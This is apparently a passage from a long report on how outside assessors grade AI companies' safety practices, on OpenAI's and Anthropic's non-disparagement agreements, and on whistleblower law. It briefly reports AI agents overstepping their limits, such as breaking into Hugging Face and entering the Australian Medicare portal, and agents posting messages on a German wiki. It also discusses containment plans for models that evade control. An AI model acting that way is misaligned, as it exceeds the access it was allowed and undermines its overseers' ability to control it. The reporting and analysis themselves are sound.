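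Guidelight AI Standards looks more narrowly at whether companies can contain and monitor their own models. Its founders are Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, and Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser there. In 2026 it graded five companies on six practices after reviewing dozens of reports on them, according to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*. One of the six is having a containment plan for when a model tries to evade human control. Such a plan states which access rights to withdraw, who may keep working with the model and when to shut it down, according to Inc. Russia's Russian-language summary of the findings.

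### One score from its items to its total

SaferAI's weights show how much a total score depends on who designs the scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) includes an earlier round of SaferAI's scoring, from July 2025. The table traces one part of that scoring, risk tolerance (the most risk a company says it will accept), for xAI, which did best on it, and for Anthropic.

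| Step | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| States its limit in words | 90% | 25% |
| States its limit partly in numbers | 75% | 0% |
| States its limit fully in numbers | 50% | 0% |
| Average of these three items, weighted equally | 71% | 8% |
| Has a process for choosing the limit | 0% | 0% |
| Risk tolerance: 80% of the average plus 20% of the process score | 57% | 7% |
| Contribution to the score for risk analysis (weight 35%) | about 20 points of 31 | about 2 points of 26 |
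| Contribution to the company's total (weight 25%) | about 5 points | about 0.6 points |

xAI's lead of 50 percentage points on risk tolerance shrinks to a lead of about 4.4 points in the total. Each of the first three items is worth only about 2.3 points out of 100, so a company that went from no numerical limit to a perfect one would hardly change its total. Someone who considers such a limit the foundation of everything else would give it far more weight, and xAI would rise.

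The weights also affect which practices score well. Meta and xAI both got 90 per cent for stating their limits in words. But Meta got zero for stating its limit in numbers, which left it with 24 per cent for risk tolerance, compared with xAI's 57. In the December study, Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining risk tolerance. xAI's score could have fallen because of stricter scoring, changes to its framework, or both.

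The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally, which also has a large effect on the scores. Anthropic's domain grades are C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, which average 2.55 on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. The published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the experts' unrounded grades. The D+ is for Existential Safety, the domain closest to the insiders' main fear. If that domain counted for half of the total and each of the others for a tenth, Anthropic would get 2.05. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would drop by similar amounts, so the ranking of the three companies would stay the same.

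### The scores

The table gives the institute's grades from July 2026, with Guidelight's overall grades in the last column.

| Company | Overall score | Existential Safety | Risk Assessment | Governance | Information Sharing | Guidelight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | C+ | B | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | C+ | C | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | C+ | C− | B− | D+ |
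| Meta | 1.32 | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | D− |

Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and the French company Mistral 0.33.

The leading companies' scores in the Future of Life Institute's safety index rose between the first edition and the second most recent, then levelled off. Anthropic scored 2.13 in the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), 2.67 in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 in July 2026. OpenAI scored 1.32, 2.31 and 2.28. The 0.03 drop changed OpenAI's grade from C+ to C in the institute's table, though the accompanying text still gives it a C+. The institute also added two indicators and a new expert between the last two editions, so a change this small is not meaningful.

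SaferAI's scores are lower still. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, the software company Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. But they calculate that a company that adopted every best practice already in use at any of the 12 would score 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

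The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the criteria changed between the two editions, so the fall is not due only to companies becoming more secretive. Some did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. IBM scored 95, so it is hard to argue that the criteria are impossible to meet, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and is not racing to build the most capable general models.

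### What the grades say about the warnings

The assessors agree most clearly with insiders about loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies, and one expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically respond to the risk of losing control by describing open research questions rather than measures they will take. Guidelight gave Anthropic and Meta the lowest marks on whether they publish a containment plan. Anthropic still tied for the best overall grade, so the overall grade doesn't show its weakness in the practice that matters most if a model escapes.

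OpenAI leads the Risk Assessment domain because it tests for a broad range of dangers and uses a variety of outside testers. But developers often pay their outside testers, and almost no company lets independent experts check its own safety evaluations. No company ran controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Internal use before that testing is complete carries its own risk, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face, in the summer's worst known incident, were running inside OpenAI. Wan and colleagues add that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so a model may have been trained on the questions.

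Incident reporting is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain and has no published grade of its own. Readers can learn little about the incidents of 2026 from OpenAI's B− for that domain. The institute stopped collecting evidence 16 days before an OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal. It also missed the agents' messages on the German wiki, because outsiders had not yet found them.

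Three of the four Governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, though Meta and Google DeepMind shared some details with the institute. The better policies offer several channels, some of them anonymous, and cover breaches of the safety framework. Even the top-scoring companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and on checking that the system works. The experts also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. Meta was the clearest case, because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement at the time.

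### Promises and conduct

Grading companies on their documents can reward one that writes well but behaves badly. xAI had the best score for risk tolerance in July 2025, yet a year later the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, published in the newsletter Transformer in July 2026, reported that xAI's latest release may have broken California's SB 53. In the same week Meta, which also has a poor reputation for safety, published an evaluation report nearly as good as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The index had just moved Meta up and xAI down, so the direction of its changes matched the companies' conduct in these two cases.

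The case for grading companies on their promises is that nobody can hold a company to a promise it has not made. SB 53 gives the wording of these promises legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But much of the wording is too vague to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as pausing development, and often do not state who has the final say. A former OpenAI employee described the same problem, saying they could never tell what the company had promised.

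### Good practice that nobody can see

Google told reporters that it had safety measures Guidelight's assessment did not reflect, but did not answer when they asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. OpenAI said it had a procedure for restricting a model's access, pausing its work and switching it off, and had already used the procedure. Meta would not say whether it had an internal plan. If unpublished plans exist and work, the grades understate how safe the companies are.

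Companies have some reason to stay vague. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told reporters that a company that breaks very specific public promises could face claims of false advertising. The most candid company may therefore take on the most legal risk, which is an argument for requiring the same disclosures from all companies.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, so a low grade may be unfair to a careful company. It also concedes that it has to assume company statements are true. This is the worse problem for anyone trying to test insiders' claims, because a high grade may rest on a statement that an employee knows to be false. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue mainly from the July hacking incidents, which they say the public knew about "only because the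 companies involved chose to tell us".

Inspecting the companies would help more than improving how they are scored. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best outside assessments lacked auditors who could draw extensively on non-public information. Two former OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Guidelight's Adler, worked on the paper.

### Graders with a cause

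Some of the graders want stricter rules, and poor grades help their case. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, blamed the bad results of December 2025 on a lack of regulation. One of the institute's indicators records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company could run excellent tests and still think that policy unwise.

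Some of the panel's members also issued or supported the warnings. Stuart Russell endorsed the June 2024 letter, David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. When the panel agrees with worried insiders, its opinion is therefore not fully independent of theirs. The institute publishes the evidence behind its grades but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores without the campaigners' grades.

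A general bias against the industry would probably lower every company's grade, so it would distort the ranking less than the grades themselves. The Stanford-led transparency index, which doesn't assess how dangerous AI is, also gives the leading companies low marks. (Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote it, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.) The agreement between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute is less informative, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks.

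### Well-graded companies with unhappy staff

Anthropic has the best overall score in the institute's index, and Jacob Coxon left the company with a public warning. The two judgements are compatible because Anthropic's lead is only relative to its competitors. Its D+ for Existential Safety is consistent with what Evan Hubinger said about having no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Google DeepMind came third, but Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon surprised and enraged some employees, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. They objected to how the military might use AI, which is one of the index's 37 indicators and barely affects the total.

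OpenAI is the harder case because it leads in risk assessment, where its staff complained of rushed tests. Graders can see from OpenAI's published evaluations which tests it ran and what they found, and a long list of tests earns a good grade. But the reports need not mention tests that the team dropped for lack of time. To learn about those, a grader would need to see the original test plan or talk to someone who had worked on it.

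## Agreements and pressures that keep employees silent

An employee who knows which safety tests a company dropped may not be free to tell a grader about them. The fifth premise of the June 2024 letter was that employees could hold the companies to account if broad confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation didn't keep them quiet. The claim about contracts is the easiest to check because former OpenAI staff leaked theirs.

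### Three promises that employees make

A confidentiality duty forbids employees from revealing what they learned at work, such as the design of an unreleased model. It usually begins when they join and continues after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based entirely on public information. A secrecy clause forbids people from mentioning that they signed the agreement.

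| Promise | Reasonable use | When it goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality duty | Keeping trade secrets from rivals and dangerous details from attackers | It covers dangers that a board or regulator needs to know about |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Ending a dispute, in return for extra money | It lasts for life, covers criticism about risk, or is the price of pay already earned |
| Secrecy clause | Hiding the size of a payment, so that the next person to leave can't demand the same | It hides a promise not to criticise, so that others mistake silence for approval |

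Non-disparagement clauses are common outside AI. Amy Spurling, who runs a human resources software company, told Fortune (2023) that she had never seen a release agreement without one. In a release, the employee gives up the right to sue, normally in return for severance pay. Employers have a plausible reason to want these clauses, since a dismissed employee can publish one side of the story and the company may be unable to reply without exposing colleagues' private affairs or inviting a lawsuit. But a common clause can still be unlawful. Fortune (2023) reported that the US labour board threw out a hospital's whole severance agreement because its terms were so broad that staff who signed would have given up their basic labour rights.

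### OpenAI's exit papers

On 17 May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging the agreement would break it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity, according to the part of Piper's report quoted in Willison (2024).

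Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper's second investigation, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The website North County Cruisers reposted the text, which describes four kinds of pressure:

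1. **A deadline for keeping equity.** Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed a separation letter that required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested units.
2. **Little time for advice.** In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
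3. **A threat to block sales.** One former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then warned that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their shares into money.
4. **Wide powers in reserve.** Altman signed incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handles staff equity. They allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and to choose who could take part in tender offers.

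The signatures show that executives approved these terms, but not that they read every clause. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, so Altman may not have known about the clauses. Kwon's explanation is harder to accept, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. When Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, the company did not answer directly.

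No evidence has emerged that OpenAI took back vested equity, but a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. OpenAI could also have kept Altman's promise not to take back equity and still punished a critic by blocking sales, because shares that their owner can never sell are worth little. The company told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

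### Releasing the former staff

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In the same message, OpenAI acknowledged that it might have told people they had to sign to keep their units, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*.

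The release left some people unsure what they could say. In *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wrote that the company's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. This person therefore asked for permission before telling anyone about the release. Another former employee pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only through a document signed by both sides, which made the legal force of an email unclear.

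More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, but only five have publicly confirmed their release, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The rest may also have been released, since most people released from a contract have no reason to announce it. Piper wrote in the LessWrong discussion that she had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the change, and that all of them, along with many others, later told her they had been released. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not been released, except people with mutual agreements.

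The secrecy clause also affected people who never signed anything. The post that began the discussion listed at least 12 former OpenAI employees who worked on AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations. When one of them did not criticise OpenAI, listeners could not tell whether that person approved of the company or had promised to keep quiet. One participant objected that people in these jobs usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway, to seem impartial. That may be true, but listeners can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it.

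### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024. AIWI cites press estimates that he was risking about $1.7 million to $2 million in vested equity. In a LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and he confirmed to another user that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. On those figures, the family would have had $2 million or more with the equity and about $300,000 to $350,000 without it.

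Refusing to sign mainly protected his right to criticise OpenAI using information he had not learned in confidence, because the confidentiality duty he had accepted on joining still applied. He wrote that he did not yet know what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was risking most of his family's wealth for a freedom he might never use, so it is easy to see why other people signed.

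The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the public had heard nothing for years because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed the agreement and then could not talk about it. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the first Vox article, and he kept his equity, which he could not have expected when he refused to sign.

### Anthropic's agreements

In summer 2024, a critic alleged on LessWrong that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that it had been removing them since 1 June, that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people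 who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish at first said some earlier agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. Anthropic then wrote that it was not claiming it had never used confidential non-disparagement agreements, and released that person from theirs.

Anthropic's practice was less coercive than OpenAI's because it never tied the agreements to vested equity. Someone who refused to sign would lose a severance payment they had not yet earned, and companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off. At least one person who left in 2023 was never offered such an agreement. But the secrecy could mislead the public just as OpenAI's did. Anthropic explained its policy change only after the allegation appeared, more than a month after it began removing the terms.

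### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the commission, which enforces US securities law, about a complaint they had filed. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's contracts:

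- The ban on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the commission.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep secret the agreements that broke the law.
- They had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

The second allegation is the most serious for AI safety, because an employee who has to ask the company's permission before going to the government cannot report it without warning it first. The whistleblowers wanted the commission to inspect every contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell all past and current staff about their rights.

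Legally protected whistleblowers had given the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI to provide, by 15 August, copies of any rewritten agreements, the number of requests employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any investigations by the commission. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that his staff had requested documents in July but OpenAI had not provided them.

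OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to go to any government agency, and that in May it had voided the non-disparagement terms for "all current and former employees." That was an overstatement, since OpenAI had made an exception for mutual agreements. The policy also only partly addressed the complaint. If a signed contract seems to remove a right that the policy grants, a cautious employee will follow the contract, because the company could enforce it in court.

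Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman, asking about OpenAI's hotline for employees, the comments employees had made on its handbook and its conflict-of-interest rules. They asked for answers by 22 August (Orrick, 2024). The commission has not announced an outcome for the whistleblowers' complaint, and AIWI found no public record of any action. The commission normally investigates in private, so this does not show that the complaint was baseless.

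### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

A company can punish a critic without a special contract. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. He and the company agree that he had raised security concerns with the board and shared a document with outsiders, but they disagree about which of these led OpenAI to fire him.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives his version. He wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or research secrets. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning. Months later, OpenAI fired him over a document on safety planning that he had shared with three outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive and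 that colleagues often asked for outside comments this way. He also says OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

OpenAI said it fired him for leaking internal information. A spokesperson said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking at about the same time. This is some evidence that the company was enforcing a rule against leaks and not only getting rid of one critic, although Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team.

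Managers may have had a third reason. One OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was willing to annoy his superiors "to a degree I found alarming". Aschenbrenner also says that a lawyer questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company and his conduct during the November 2023 board crisis. He was one of the few employees who did not sign the letter calling for Altman's return.

The written warning and a record of the dismissal meeting could show which account is right, but neither is public. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he was punished for taking a concern to the board, one of the places where the June 2024 signatories wanted employees to be able to raise concerns. By October 2025 he was running a hedge fund with more than $1.5 billion, but a researcher without his investors and connections would have had more to fear from dismissal.

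### Shares, visas and friends

Staff with unsold shares have a reason not to hurt their company's reputation even if nobody threatens them. A former OpenAI researcher who had started his own company told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about what would happen to his locked-up equity, which was a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

Employees have much more money at stake than when Kokotajlo left. OpenAI was worth some $80 billion in May 2024 and about $852 billion two years later, according to Tech Brew. If his stake had grown at the same rate, it would have reached $18 million to $21 million, though new shares issued to investors would have reduced that. After a company goes public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, it eventually loses much of its control over when former staff can sell their shares, but they still lose money if their criticism lowers the price.

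Foreign employees whose visas depend on their jobs could also lose the right to stay in the country, as well as their salary, if they are dismissed. It is hard to measure how many stay silent for this reason, because they leave no record of it.

Some former staff think personal and professional ties matter more than money. One had sold their OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and wrote in the LessWrong discussion that financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They thought confidentiality was a stronger restraint, since it covers any criticism based on something seen inside the company. Companies can also become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce rules against them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. Many researchers also want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners, and cancelling an exit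 agreement removes none of these pressures.

### Internal channels and published policies

An employee who can't speak publicly may still be able to report a danger inside the company. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to *Call on AI companies*, which urged the others to do the same. When asked about this for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said it expected to share more soon, and Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies. Anthropic had also published a policy by July 2026.

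The campaign for publication met some resistance. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent the organisation a cease-and-desist letter.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised on 12 January 2026, has a separate category for AI safety concerns and encourages staff to report possible misconduct even if they are unsure that it qualifies. AIWI's preliminary review found that the protection against retaliation might be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that the people who handle reports were not clearly separate from executives, lawyers and human resources staff. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had made a similar complaint about the earlier version, under which reports went through the legal team that would have to defend OpenAI against them.

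In 2024, Anthropic employees described their company's channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Current and former staff could report anonymously on an outside company's platform and log in again to answer questions. Reports went to McCandlish, who was then responsible for the policy, or to Daniela Amodei, a board member and the chief executive's sister. Someone outside the company pointed out that an employee might not want to bring her a complaint about her brother. An employee conceded that no software can hide a person's identity if nobody else could have known about the problem.

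Companies also differ in whether their contracts allow staff to use outside channels. AIWI reports that the Future of Life Institute gave only Anthropic 10 out of 10, for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta and xAI got zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

AIWI wants companies to publish how many internal reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied reporters are, because a written policy does not show whether the reporting channel works. A high share of anonymous reports might mean that staff do not trust management. AIWI found that in six cases where the whistleblower's name is public, all six tried internal channels before going outside the company. This doesn't prove that the channels usually fail, because a concern that managers fix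 quietly never becomes a public case.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Aschenbrenner's own memo supports the companies' argument that they have to keep some information secret. If foreign governments are trying to steal OpenAI's research, the company has to set and enforce strict rules about which documents employees can share outside it.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic later backed the Californian law that protects some whistleblowers. The trade-secret objection has some force against a right to publish confidential information, but much less against confidential reports to a regulator, who can also keep a trade secret. It cannot justify a ban on criticism that uses only public information.

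### Employees who now speak openly

In September 2026, current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind criticised their industry under their own names, and some estimated the chance that it would kill everyone. In June 2024, only one current employee had signed a much milder letter under his own name. Staff evidently felt safer expressing such fears than they had two years earlier, at least if they were senior or their chief executive was saying similar things.

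But they were mostly giving opinions, which a confidentiality duty does not forbid. The people who told reporters that colleagues had resisted an investigation at OpenAI, or that unreleased models were hard to control, still withheld their names. The fifth premise therefore remains strongest for specific, unpublished information, which outsiders need most. A better test of the new openness would be whether a current employee could describe a failed safety test or a hidden incident under their own name and keep their job.

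## Legal protection for employees who warn

The sixth premise of the June 2024 letter was that ordinary whistleblower law would not protect employees who warn about AI, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the dangers of AI break no law. This was largely true at the time. California has since extended protection to some of these warnings, and a bill before the US Congress would extend it further, but neither protects employees who go to the press.

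### What ordinary whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing employees for certain reports. Most set conditions on the subject of the report, the employee's grounds for making it and who receives it. The recipient usually has to be a public authority or someone inside the organisation with the power to deal with the problem.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law. Employees of private companies are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. California's general whistleblower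 law is one of these, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the state's newer AI law by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Lawmakers have a practical reason to protect only employees who report a violation of the law, because a court can compare a report with a statute, but to assess a danger it has to judge how much risk is acceptable. This limit does little harm in industries where safety rules already forbid most serious dangers. Few such rules existed for AI in 2024, so the limit excluded many of the most important reports from protection.

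After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor appointed a group of experts to advise on AI policy. Their draft report seemed to protect employees who reported lawful dangers only if the company had violated its own policies. The Institute for Law & AI called this limitation highly unusual in its comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). The limitation would also have let a company reduce its employees' protection by writing a weaker policy. The experts' final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent.

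Securities law is a partial exception. A company that misleads investors about the safety of its models may be breaking the law even if no rule forbids the danger itself. In such cases AI employees can seek protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The long list of risks in Anthropic's share prospectus may therefore help its staff, because an employee who knows that one of those statements is materially false has a violation to report.

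The Securities and Exchange Commission also enforces Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies from imposing agreements that would stop people from reporting to the commission. A company can break the rule even if its agreement has not silenced anyone. The commission brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

Unlike most states, New York protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 of its labour law lets them report the activity to a public body, but they normally have to try to alert a supervisor first.

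### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to any developer that trains a general AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The strongest protection is for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have. The legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it, and the definition does not mention former employees.

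Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
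- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out many of the harms that worry insiders, such as job losses and chatbots that flatter vulnerable users. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An employee with concerns like hers could not easily use this part of SB 53, because danger to children from an ordinary chatbot does not match any of the three kinds of conduct.

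The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a danger, but does not have to be right. Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would probably not be specific enough, though a test in which a particular model escaped its isolated test environment might be.

Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules, which may be more useful than the protection for reporting dangers. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. In Jacob Hilton's example from 2024, managers gave testers too little time, and the employee who noticed had no violation to report. If the framework promises a thorough test, breaking that promise is now illegal, and even employees outside the safety teams can report it under California's general whistleblower law. However, the frameworks are often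 vaguely worded, which weakens this protection.

The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager of the employee or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It does not list journalists or the state's Office of Emergency Services, the agency to which companies must report critical safety incidents. An employee who told that office about a danger that broke no law could therefore be unprotected.

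Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting what they believe in good faith to be a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director the report accuses. This is close to the process the letter's signatories wanted for reaching the board, except that the company still runs it.

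If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. They first have to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This shift in the burden of proof matters because a company usually controls the records that would reveal its motive. A court can halt the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

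SB 53 also forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. But its fines of up to $1 million apply to breaches of the transparency rules, not to silencing staff. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the law a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. It is too early to judge how well the law works, because the attorney general does not have to start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of employees' reports until January 2027.

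### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models signed in December 2025, contains no employee protections, although an early draft did. Employees in the state have to rely on section 740. When they warn of a danger that breaks no law, that section is in some ways more generous than SB 53, because it has no threshold of 50 casualties and protects employees whatever their job.

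The AI Act extends the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had opened an encrypted online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously. For the roughly eight months in between, the directive did not protect employees from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act through the tool.

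The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It applies to breaches of law, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without literally breaking it. It also protects people who go public if they have reported to an authority that took no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The directive takes effect through national laws, so it is most useful to people who work in Europe, but most of the staff who have issued warnings work in California.

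### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect people who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or security lapses that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology. It would also protect those who report "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers this last provision the most important because it fills a significant gap in existing law.

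The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and courts have not interpreted "substantial and specific" danger as requiring a catastrophe, according to Sayidali and colleagues. But the bill is narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because it protects a report that the employer has failed to respond properly to a danger, whereas SB 53 protects a report that the danger exists. A researcher who went to the government while managers were still investigating might have a weaker claim under the federal bill.

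Under the bill, current and former employees and independent contractors could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a suitable person inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's weak security would fit the bill's definition of a security lapse well, and the board members who received it could probably have investigated. But OpenAI said it dismissed him for sharing a different document with outside researchers, which the bill would not have protected.

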